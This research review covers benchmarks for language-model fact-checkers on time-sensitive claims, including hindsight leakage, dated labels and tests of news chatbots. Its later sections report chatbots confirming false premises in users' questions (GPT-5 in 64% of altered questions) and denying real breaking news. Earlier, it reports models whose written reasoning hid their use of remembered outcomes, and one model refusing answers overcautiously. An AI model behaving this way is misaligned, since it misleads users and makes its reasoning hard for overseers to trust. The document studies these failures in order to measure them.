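The rankings stayed mostly the same, but this doesn't show that an old key is safe to use, because Kuissi and colleagues had replaced the relevance judgments. They kept the old key facts, which came from answers written for earlier versions of the software. A document from a rival toolkit can support such a fact even if the original advice no longer works in LangChain. Kuissi and colleagues warn that in other collections, such as Wikipedia, the answers may change, and researchers may then need to write new key facts for each date.

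### Replacing the questions or the answers

An obvious fix is to keep writing new questions. Every Saturday, *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and *The Week*, and accepted answers until the next set came out. Over the first year, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 66.5% correctly with a Google search and 44.9% without one.

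New questions can't have expired answers, and no model can have been trained on them. But models tested in different weeks answer different questions, and 30 questions are too few for a precise score. A model that gets 70% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 54% to 86% in a single week. The timing of the search also mattered. GPT-3's accuracy held up for about a day after the questions appeared and then fell considerably. A test like this also needs harder questions as models improve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA* page now lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

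In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) kept the questions and updated the answers instead. Their test, FreshQA, has 600 questions of four types. Some have answers that almost never change, some have answers that change over several years, and some have answers that change within a year. Questions of the fourth type rest on a false premise, such as that Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. Each question has a date for its next review, so the maintainers can spend their time on answers that are likely to have changed. The test leaves out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week.

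A question can also move from one type to another. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but it would become a fast-changing question if Musk remarried. In April 2023, GPT-4 without a search tool got no more than 15% of the fast-changing questions right.

Fixed questions make results from different months easier to compare, but developers can train on them, and somebody has to keep checking the answers. The FreshLLMs maintainers promised updates "weekly or upon request" on their project page. A copy of that page on Ecosyste.ms lists 54 dated versions between February 2024 and May 2025, so they largely kept this promise for more than a year. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) still uses fresh news to test models that search the web.

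Software could do some of the checking. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 looking up current answers to 798 time-sensitive questions, or about six cents each. But one lookup in ten was wrong, so an automatic update would introduce new errors into the key. A person should at least check each answer the software would change.

### Attaching a date to each label

Another fix is to state when each label was true, as Niwa and colleagues did in their Japanese fact-checking test, JSFactCheckBench. Its 1,913 claims are based on 85 questions. The answers to 39 of those questions (46%) can change, and 21 of them could change within a year.

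The reference time is the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim names a date. For example, a chatbot's claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is labeled Refuted as of February 15, 2026. If Japan introduced a fee in 2027, that label would still be correct for its date, but an undated label would become false.

Careful labels are expensive. Three annotators judged each claim, which took about nine minutes of their combined time and cost about $7.50. When two other annotators relabeled 50 of the claims, all the labels agreed for 94% of them. If the changeable questions produced a proportional share of the claims, rechecking those claims would cost about $6,600.

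Niwa and colleagues also tested whether models use the date by giving six models the same claims with and without the reference time. When they included it, they also told the model to judge the claim as of that day, not as of its training data. The table shows how much each score changed, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Full page | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
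| Llama-3.1-Swallow | −0.026 | −0.007 | +0.013 | +0.063 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | −0.026 | −0.029 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| LLM-jp-4 | −0.011 | −0.011 | +0.005 | −0.006 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | −0.001 | +0.021 | +0.035 | +0.003 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.008 | +0.006 | +0.015 | +0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.007 | +0.008 | +0.008 | +0.002 |

Stating the date raised the score in 13 of the 24 comparisons and lowered it in 10. The first two models and Mistral-Nemo-Ja each had at least one statistically significant change, and the other three had none. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the three affected models may link their stored knowledge to particular times. But these models are small and may just be sensitive to any change in the prompt. That would also explain why Qwen3-Swallow did worse with the date even when it was given the deciding passage.

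Kasai and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern in 2022. When GPT-3 could search, adding dates to the question and the articles raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3%, but when it couldn't, adding the date to the question lowered its accuracy from 45.8% to 39.7%. Those figures cover only six weeks of questions, so chance may account for part of the differences.

The small effects in JSFactCheckBench don't show that models ignore dates. The stated date was the day the researchers collected the evidence, so a model that followed the evidence would usually have been right without using the date. A stronger experiment would test models on the same claim at two dates with different correct verdicts, but JSFactCheckBench has only one date per claim. Because that date is also the evidence date, the benchmark can't show whether a judge would have been right before later evidence came out. LiveFact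 is better suited to that question because it supplies evidence in dated slices.

### Letting models challenge the labels

Dating a label doesn't help if the label was wrong on that date. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that experts make many such mistakes when the material is difficult. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in *deep research reports* on their own fields. These reports are long literature surveys that AI agents write after searching the web.

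Among the 621 claims, the researchers hid 143 whose correct label they already knew. They had planted errors in 120 of these, for example by swapping the findings of two papers or turning "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" into one in every 300. Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

Huang and colleagues therefore treat the answer key as something that models may dispute. In their procedure, *Audit-then-Score*, experts write a first version of the key with a label for each claim. Each round then has five steps:

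1. A model, the *challenger*, judges every claim and gives its reasons.
2. Wherever its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict and its evidence as a challenge.
3. An *auditor*, who may be an expert or another model, compares these reasons with the ones behind the current label. The auditor accepts the challenge if the new reasons are stronger.
4. The accepted verdicts and reasons replace the old ones, which produces a new version of the key.
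5. The researchers score the challenger's original verdicts against the new version.

If a challenger disagrees with 30 of 100 labels and the auditor accepts 20 of its challenges, the challenger's score rises from 70% to 90%. Another model that agreed with those 20 old labels loses 20 points, even though its answers are the same. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the key, so Huang and colleagues keep the old versions to let researchers rescore earlier results.

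They ran three rounds with the experts as auditors. The first challenger was SmolAgents, an existing agent running on GPT-4.1, and the next two were versions of their own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval.

| Round | Challenger | Expert accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
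| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

A judge that rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so the final 90.9% is less impressive than it looks. The hidden claims mainly measure whether experts catch errors, and are a much weaker measure of how often experts reject true claims.

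There was also no comparison group of experts who rechecked the claims without a model's help, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. But in Huang and colleagues' published breakdown of decisions, the experts didn't correct any of the hidden claims that both they and the model had got wrong, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Do the labels drift towards what models believe?

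If models propose every revision, the answer key might slowly come to record what models agree on. The same breakdown gives some evidence about this, and its figures match those from the first round.

| Expert at first | Model | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
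| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The experts changed their minds in 80% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, but in only 17% of cases where they were right and the model was wrong, so they were not just copying the model. After the audit, they were right on about 80% of the hidden claims, compared with 73% for the model alone.

The larger danger is the 11.2% of claims that both the expert and the challenger got wrong. Only a disagreement triggers an audit, so a claim isn't audited if the challenger repeats an expert's mistake. These shared mistakes made up more than half of the errors left after the audit. A later challenger can still expose them, and the accuracy gains in the next two rounds suggest that this happened. But if all the challengers picked up the same error from similar training text, further rounds wouldn't remove it.

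DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage in the final comparison, because it had proposed the revisions to the key in the last two rounds. It then came top on the resulting key, scoring 83.4% against 69.1% for the best rival on the same underlying model. SmolAgents had proposed revisions too and scored only 68.8%, so proposing them doesn't guarantee a high score. Still, experts had spent two rounds reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, and none of the later rivals got to challenge the key. Huang and colleagues said this was because none of them beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims.

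Results on older tests are more independent, but they have a bias of their own. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After experts reviewed the disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. The experts didn't review the cases where DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed, so the review could only raise the score. Auditing a random sample of all the claims would be fairer and would also find some of the mistakes that models and experts share.

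The researchers acknowledge the risk of drift. They plan to use models as auditors for most future updates, with a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. They will also keep checking accuracy on the hidden claims. That should show whether auditors are getting worse at spotting planted errors, but not whether they hold a false belief about a disputed question, because a hidden claim needs an answer that somebody already knows.

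Audit-then-Score also doesn't record whether a label changed because it was wrong from the start or because new evidence came out. One claim in SciFact is that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Its label, Supported, fits a 2011 study. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because newer research linked long-term use to a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. An auditor would first have to decide whether that research contradicts the claim, since it covers milder conditions such as high blood pressure. If the research does contradict it, the old label was still reasonable in 2011, so the answer key should keep that label with its date and add the new verdict.

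## How can a fact-checker be tested on what was knowable at the time?

Putting a date on a label doesn't stop a model from using later knowledge. A model asked to judge the claim about ADHD drugs as of 2011 may still reject it because its training text included the newer studies. This is *hindsight leakage*, the use of information that did not exist when the claim was made. It makes a fact-checker look better in a test than it will be in use, where it must judge new rumors before later evidence exists.

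Later information can reach a model through its training data or through a search tool that returns pages published after the claim. The two problems need separate fixes, because filtering search results doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and a model with an early training cutoff can still retrieve later pages.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* measured both routes on the same claims. Most of its results come from AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had examined. AVeriTeC pairs each claim with questions, answers found on the web, and a verdict. *No Hindsight* kept only the 2,795 claims labeled Supported or Refuted.

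### Testing for remembered outcomes

The researchers first asked Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to call each claim true or false without any evidence. They then replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders and asked again. A model would most likely use names to recall an outcome, so a model that relies on memory should do worse without them. The table covers the 2,554 claims that contained such names.

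| | Original claims | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Supported claims called true | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| Refuted claims called false | 84.6% | 93.7% |

Accuracy fell by only 3 points because 68% of the claims are false, and the model got more of those right. With the names hidden, it did no better than a judge that calls every claim false.

Hiding names also removes information that an honest fact-checker needs. One of the claims was that Kanye West was running for president in 2020. Without the names and the date, the claim is only that some rapper is running for president somewhere, which nobody could check. In another claim, the software mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the claim became that a country had developed a vaccine to fight somebody.

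To separate memory from this loss of information, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Hiding the names raised the share of supported claims it labeled true from 39% to 69%. Microsoft's phi-4, which is recent enough for its training text to include the outcomes, behaved like Qwen, and its share fell from 28% to 4%. The researchers concluded that most of Qwen's 29-point drop came from remembered outcomes.

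But GPT-2-XL is a poor control. Its published scores imply that it labeled about 29% of the false claims true, compared with 39% of the true ones, so it had little skill to lose. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show how a weak control can inflate an estimate of leakage. They found no significant leakage in a newer Qwen model when they compared it with GPT-5, which they chose because its performance varied over time in a similar way. The estimate rose when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead. A capable model can draw on more information about Kanye West than GPT-2-XL can, including facts that were public before the claim, and hiding his name keeps it from using those facts too. The 29 points are therefore better treated as an upper limit on the effect of remembered outcomes.

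The researchers also tried to remove knowledge of outcomes from a small classifier trained on Qwen's internal activations. They measured leakage by how much the classifier's inputs helped predict a written description of what eventually happened. Penalizing leakage during training had little effect. Reducing the inputs from eight numbers to two worked better, cutting the leakage measure from 0.168 to 0.046 while the classifier's score fell from 0.607 to 0.577. But 41% of the descriptions contained verdict words or negations that the researchers had tried to ban, so the measure partly reflects the label itself.

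### Dating the evidence

To measure the second route, the researchers needed to know when each page of evidence came out. AVeriTeC records when a web archive saved a page, which may be years after it was published. The researchers therefore looked for a date on the page itself and used the archive date only if they found none.

| Best date found | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the web address | 533 | 9.6% |
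| Publication date in the page's metadata | 1,603 | 28.8% |
| Other date on the page | 96 | 1.7% |
| Archive date only | 2,252 | 40.5% |
| None | 1,081 | 19.4% |

Of the 2,232 answers whose source page gave a date, 419 (19%) came from pages published after the claim, although Schlichtkrull and colleagues had set out to avoid this. An archive date shows that a page existed before the claim only if the page was saved before the claim, since a page saved later could be older or newer than the claim. The researchers left undated and late-archived pages out of their *point-in-time* evidence, which was meant to include only what existed when the claim was made. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand.

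They then gave Qwen3-14B each claim with up to five pieces of evidence, either from the point-in-time set or from all of AVeriTeC. The last column of the table shows each group's gap multiplied by its share of the claims.

| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | All evidence | Gap in points | Contribution to overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No datable earlier evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 | 4.9 |
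| Some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 | 6.3 |

For the first group, the model had evidence in one test and none in the other, so the 9-point gap partly reflects the benefit of having any evidence at all. The model had evidence both times only in the second group, so the study counts 3.1 points as strict hindsight. It treats even that as an upper limit because some of the excluded pages may have been early but undated.

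The study's introduction describes the 3.1 points as part of the overall 6.3-point gap, but they are an average over 46% of the claims, so they contribute only 1.4 points to it. Hindsight probably also explains some of the 9 points, since some of the pages that the first group gained must have come out after the claim. It is unclear how many, because although about 8% of the evidence that the model received from the full set was demonstrably later than the claim, another 60% had no usable date.

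The same experiment on QuanTemp++ found practically no gap (0.05 points). *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) introduced this collection of about 15,000 claims involving numbers or dates. The two conditions were almost the same, since 91% of the evidence the model received from the full set also qualified as point-in-time, and for 70% of the claims the model saw the same evidence both times.

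Demonstrably late evidence made up a similar share of both collections, 6% of QuanTemp++ and 8% of AVeriTeC. The collections differ mainly in how much evidence has no usable date, which was only 3% in QuanTemp++. Much of AVeriTeC's gap therefore probably comes from excluding undated pages, whether or not they were late.

QuanTemp++ may also contain leaks that this comparison can't detect. V and colleagues gave a language model the finished fact-check and had it write the search queries. For a claim that Narendra Modi broke an election rule by addressing a rally, the model wrote queries about the "silence period" before voting because the fact-check had discussed it. Somebody checking the claim on the day might not have known to look for that. V and colleagues also relied on a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages, and such filters let some through.

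### Search filters that let later facts through

Much of what researchers know about these leaks comes from *backtesting*, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched for pages from before the day each question opened, and had a language model rate how much information from after that day each page contained.

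| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major later information | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Website owners often update a page without changing its date. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missiles, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that was harmless except that its list of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023. A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also reveal an answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

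Google returned pages containing later information more often for older questions. Such pages made up 46% of its results for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. This makes it harder to rebuild the evidence for old fact-checks with a search engine.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to forecast. They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without pages, 0.242 with pages free of leaks, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The researchers chose the 93 questions because a search had revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

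Even after every late page is removed, the ranking of search results can reveal later knowledge. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of then. The pages may all be correctly dated, but today's search engine ranks pages higher if they later became important. This ranking would give a hint to a judge assessing, as of early 2020, the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

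The choice of questions can also leak the answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes the question because its answer is already settled, the answer must be no. In one published forecasting test, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer for this kind of reason.

### Cutoff dates and instructions to forget

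Researchers can rule out remembered outcomes by testing models only on claims made after their training cutoff, but the cutoffs developers publish are approximate. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, and it answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15. That may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the published cutoff or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit as long as nobody changes the weights or puts later news in the model's instructions.

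An easier method would be to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. About 200 of the questions had been settled before every model's training cutoff, and the rest after every cutoff. Human forecasters had found the two groups about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the models should have done about equally well on both if the instruction worked. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in performance between the two groups.

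Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. When models trained to reason at length wrote out their thinking under this instruction, 98.8% of it was free of later facts. Yet their advantage on the older questions was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* goes further by checking each fact the model cites and allowing only those from before the reference date into the final answer. But a model that remembers the outcome could still favor the permitted facts that point to it.

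Background knowledge, rather than leakage, may explain some of the gap that Li and colleagues measured. A model's training text covers the months before its cutoff well, which legitimately helps it with questions from that period. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have remembered an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061, not far below the gaps that Li and colleagues found. Zhang and Stadie also proved that researchers can't separate leakage from this *recency* effect using scores alone, however many questions they ask.

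Researchers can test for leakage in two ways. The first is to look for a sudden change at the model's cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while remembered outcomes stop at the cutoff. Li and colleagues report such jumps for two models, each at its own cutoff. These jumps are stronger evidence of leakage than the overall gap they report. The second is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes, which works as long as recency affects both models equally.

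Even a faint memory can distort a score. Suppose a model's honest forecast is p, the outcome is y, and memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from p to y. The error shrinks from p − y to (1 − w)(p − y), so the Brier score improves by

(p − y)² × w(2 − w).

If w is 0.5, the model gets 75% of the benefit of remembering the outcome perfectly. For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that happened scores 0.36. With w at 0.5, the forecast rises to 70%, which scores 0.09. By the same formula, leakage matters most where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong, which for a fact-checker means the surprising claims on which people most need its help.

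Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes for one copy. One document stating the outcome improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. Their formula predicted the pattern fairly well but overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions.

### Fresh events with evidence in slices

The surest way to keep a fact-checker from relying on remembered outcomes is to test it on very recent events. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 737 world news events from November 2025 and 4,392 claims about them. Each event has three sets of evidence, ending three days before the headline date, on that date, and three days after it.

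Each answer gets two scores. *Classification mode* compares it with the final verdict, regardless of what evidence the model had. *Inference mode* compares it with the verdict that the evidence so far could justify, which is close to the label y(c, t, s) with s moving from slice to slice. In inference mode, a true claim counts as "ambiguous" until there is enough evidence to confirm it.

| Evidence ends | Real | Fake | Ambiguous | Accuracy of always answering "ambiguous" |
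|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 | 84.2% |
| On the headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 | 36.4% |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 | 33.9% |

Xu and colleagues tested 22 models, 18 of them in the main comparison. On the earliest slice, none did as well in inference mode as a judge that ignores the claim and always answers "ambiguous". A small Qwen model came closest, with 83.1%. The next table shows some of the results, along with calculated scores for the judge that always gives the same answer. *Macro-F1* averages the scores for the three labels, so a judge can't do well on it by using only the most common one. The last column averages accuracy and macro-F1 over both modes and all three slices.

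| Model | Accuracy, earliest slice | Macro-F1, earliest slice | Accuracy, latest slice | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 54.5 | 82.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.2 | 50.8 | 81.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 80.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7 | 33.5 | 69.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 60.3 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
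| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 30.9 |

Xu and colleagues credit the better models with "epistemic humility", meaning that they recognize when a claim can't yet be verified. They measure this as accuracy in inference mode minus accuracy in classification mode on the earliest slice. Llama-3.1-8B scores highest, at 38 points. But the two answer keys differ only on claims that later turned out real or fake, and on those claims every answer of "ambiguous" raises the score. A judge that answered "ambiguous" to every claim would get 51 points, the highest possible score.

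Xu and colleagues warn that a model that always guesses the same label would score well on accuracy, and they report macro-F1 for that reason, but they don't apply the warning to their measure of humility. A humble judge should also commit to a verdict once the evidence arrives. Llama-3.1-8B does this poorly, getting only half the claims right on the latest slice. GPT-5.2 does better, with the best macro-F1 in the main comparison on the earliest slice and 77% accuracy on the latest, but it is somewhat too cautious. Of the 1,390 fake claims that the evidence already contradicted on the headline date, it called 3 real and 147 ambiguous, and refused to answer 83.

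### Claims written by a model

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote LiveFact's claims after reading the headline and all the evidence, including the latest slice. For the ambiguous claims, it was instructed to include details that nobody could verify, such as a politician's private motive or an unrecorded gesture. One example was the claim that China delayed a spacecraft docking by 45 minutes so that it would coincide with the evening television news. Such claims stay ambiguous however long a judge waits. About a third of the test therefore measures whether a model can recognize unverifiable claims, which is useful but different from judging when to wait for more evidence.

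A judge might also recognize these claims by their style. On the earliest slice, a judge that followed the evidence and otherwise answered "ambiguous" would score about 49% in classification mode. gpt-oss-120b scored 56%, so it must have guessed some outcomes correctly, either because they were plausible or because the claims o4-mini made up were easy to spot. The researchers reviewed every claim at least three times, but no outside reviewers took part. Real rumors are messier than these claims, which come in one true, one false and one ambiguous version of each event.

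LiveFact also gives models little evidence because, to respect copyright, it stores only the title, source and publication time of each page. This prevents later information from leaking in through updated articles and lists of related stories, but it means the benchmark tests only how well a model can judge claims from headlines.

LiveFact tests for memorization by replacing real names with invented ones in both the claim and the evidence, which is better than hiding names because the claim can still be checked. Xu and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model that they had deliberately trained on the test's answers. It scored 99.9% on the original claims and 84.8% on the renamed ones, while the version without that training scored 77.0% and 71.4%. The larger drop revealed the memorization, but renaming didn't remove all of its benefit. The test will be needed more as LiveFact ages, because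 models trained since November 2025 may have its events in their training data.

### Dated statistics

Models often misjudge statistical claims, even though every figure comes with a year. Strong and Vlachos (2025), in *TSVer*, matched 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organizations with 400 sets of yearly figures from Our World in Data, a website that compiles official statistics. Annotators marked the figures and years that mattered for each claim. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict for 63.6% of the test claims and GPT-5.2 for 62.9%, a difference of two claims. About 54% of the claims in the collection are false, so the models did only moderately better than a judge that calls every claim false.

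Much of the difficulty was in choosing which years to compare. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, made a claim about emissions and economic growth. Gemini compared 1990 with 2019 and found support for the claim. The annotators used 1990 to 2020, because the original fact-check had criticized Johnson for relying on old figures that left out the pandemic. Gemini scored highest of the models at finding the right figures and years, but its score was only 28 out of 100.

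TSVer tests whether a model uses the right reference time, but it can't test the evidence date. Each figure is labelled with the year it describes, but statistical offices often publish figures much later and then revise them. TSVer has only one version of each set of figures. To judge what Johnson could have known, a test would need the tables as they stood on the day he spoke. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in finance, where many databases show the energy company Enron's restated earnings instead of the ones investors saw at the time.

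### What a sound test needs

A sound test would use real claims, collected as they appear after every tested model has been released. Its makers would save the pages available on the day each claim appears and let the models search only those copies. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such snapshots, though they did not test them. The search queries should come from the claim alone, and the ranking of results should not depend on later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking with an older model or simple word matching, though this gives worse results.

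People would then label each claim at each evidence date, and could answer "not enough evidence". The results should give scores for each label separately, alongside those of a model given no evidence and a judge that always gives the same answer. No collection described here does all of this. AVeriTeC uses real claims but gives each only one verdict, while LiveFact has a label for each date but uses artificial claims.

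Applying these standards to old claims can mean discarding many of them. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* found no datable earlier evidence for 54% of claims, and leaving those out would make the margin of error about 50% larger. It would also skew the test towards subjects covered by well-run websites, because social media posts and paywalled articles often lack a usable date.

Keeping the claims instead gives models credit for verdicts that no evidence in front of them could justify. Qwen3-14B got 74.6% of these claims right with nothing to read. The study had removed "not enough evidence" from the possible labels, so a model could get no credit for answering that it couldn't tell. Relabeling the 1,361 claims using only what was knowable on the day they were made would cost about $10,000 at the Japanese fact-checking test's rate of $7.50 per claim, and annotators still couldn't consult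 pages that nobody saved.

For some claims, there may have been no evidence to save at the time. If good evidence against a rumor usually appears only after the rumor has spread, even a perfect judge would have to answer "not enough evidence" to many new claims.

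## How accurate are chatbots on breaking news?

Chatbots that search the web answer questions about events that are only hours old, often before any fact-checker has looked at them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do this. From February 9 to 22, 2026, the researchers collected each day's top articles from six BBC News services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots answered the questions, usually within a day of the article's publication. They had to find the evidence themselves, whereas LiveFact supplies it.

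Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 means little.

Multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers turned off web search, the chatbots still got 51% to 61% of the English questions right, although blind guessing would have scored 20%. They evidently used background knowledge to rule out some options. On April 6, the researchers asked one day's questions in both formats, and accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 70% without them. The language models that graded the open answers marked "I could not find this" as wrong, so some of the roughly 30% marked wrong would not have misinformed a reader.

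### Errors that begin with the search

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant. In another 33%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. A further 19% came from mistakes in handling the evidence, such as misreading an article or overriding it with a prior belief, and the other 9% were badly formatted answers. These shares are rough, because all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors.

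Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English pages, and cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. English shipping sites put it at 10% to 12%, and a chatbot that relied on one of them was marked wrong. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because the researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, and BBC Hindi runs more of the local stories that are difficult for chatbots in any language.

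The sailors example also shows a weakness in the answer key, which accepts only the BBC's figure. The two sources may have measured different things, and a good fact-checker would report both figures. Some of the 33% are therefore disagreements between sources rather than falsehoods.

Access to the BBC varied too. Grok cited it in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude and GPT-5 almost never did. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and a company that respects the restriction has to find the same facts elsewhere. The ranking may partly reflect which chatbots had access to the articles.

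### Questions that contain a mistake

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false detail. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 English questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". They counted an answer as correct if the chatbot declined to choose any of the other five. Separately, they recorded whether the chatbot's reasoning pointed out the false detail in the question.

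| Chatbot | Pointed out the mistake | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On the unaltered questions, the same four had scored between 88% and 96%.

A chatbot can lose a point even if it corrects a mistake in the question and gives the right figure. One question asked what share of the Project 2025 policies the White House had started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC had reported 53% but attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that chose 53% and explained where the figure came from would have lost the point. This may explain much of the difference between Claude's two scores.

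Grok's high score is also hard to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues think its search often found the right facts even when it hadn't detected the false detail in the question. But the correct answer was to decline, so Grok may have scored well because it found no support for any of the options. GPT-5's result is clearer and more worrying. It accepted the false detail in 64% of the questions, so it would usually have confirmed a user's mistake.

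### When a chatbot doesn't search

A chatbot can also reject a true premise. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump announced it a few hours later. For *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, WIRED asked four services that morning why the United States had done this. Gemini explained the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude first replied that it knew of no such event as of its January 2025 cutoff, then searched and summarized the news. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and said Maduro was still in power. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

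None of the models could have known about the capture from training. Gemini and Claude were right because they searched, while ChatGPT evidently answered from its training data, which ended in September 2024. That data can't settle a claim about January 2026, so the correct verdict without a search was "not enough evidence". ChatGPT instead treated the event's absence from the data as proof that it hadn't happened.

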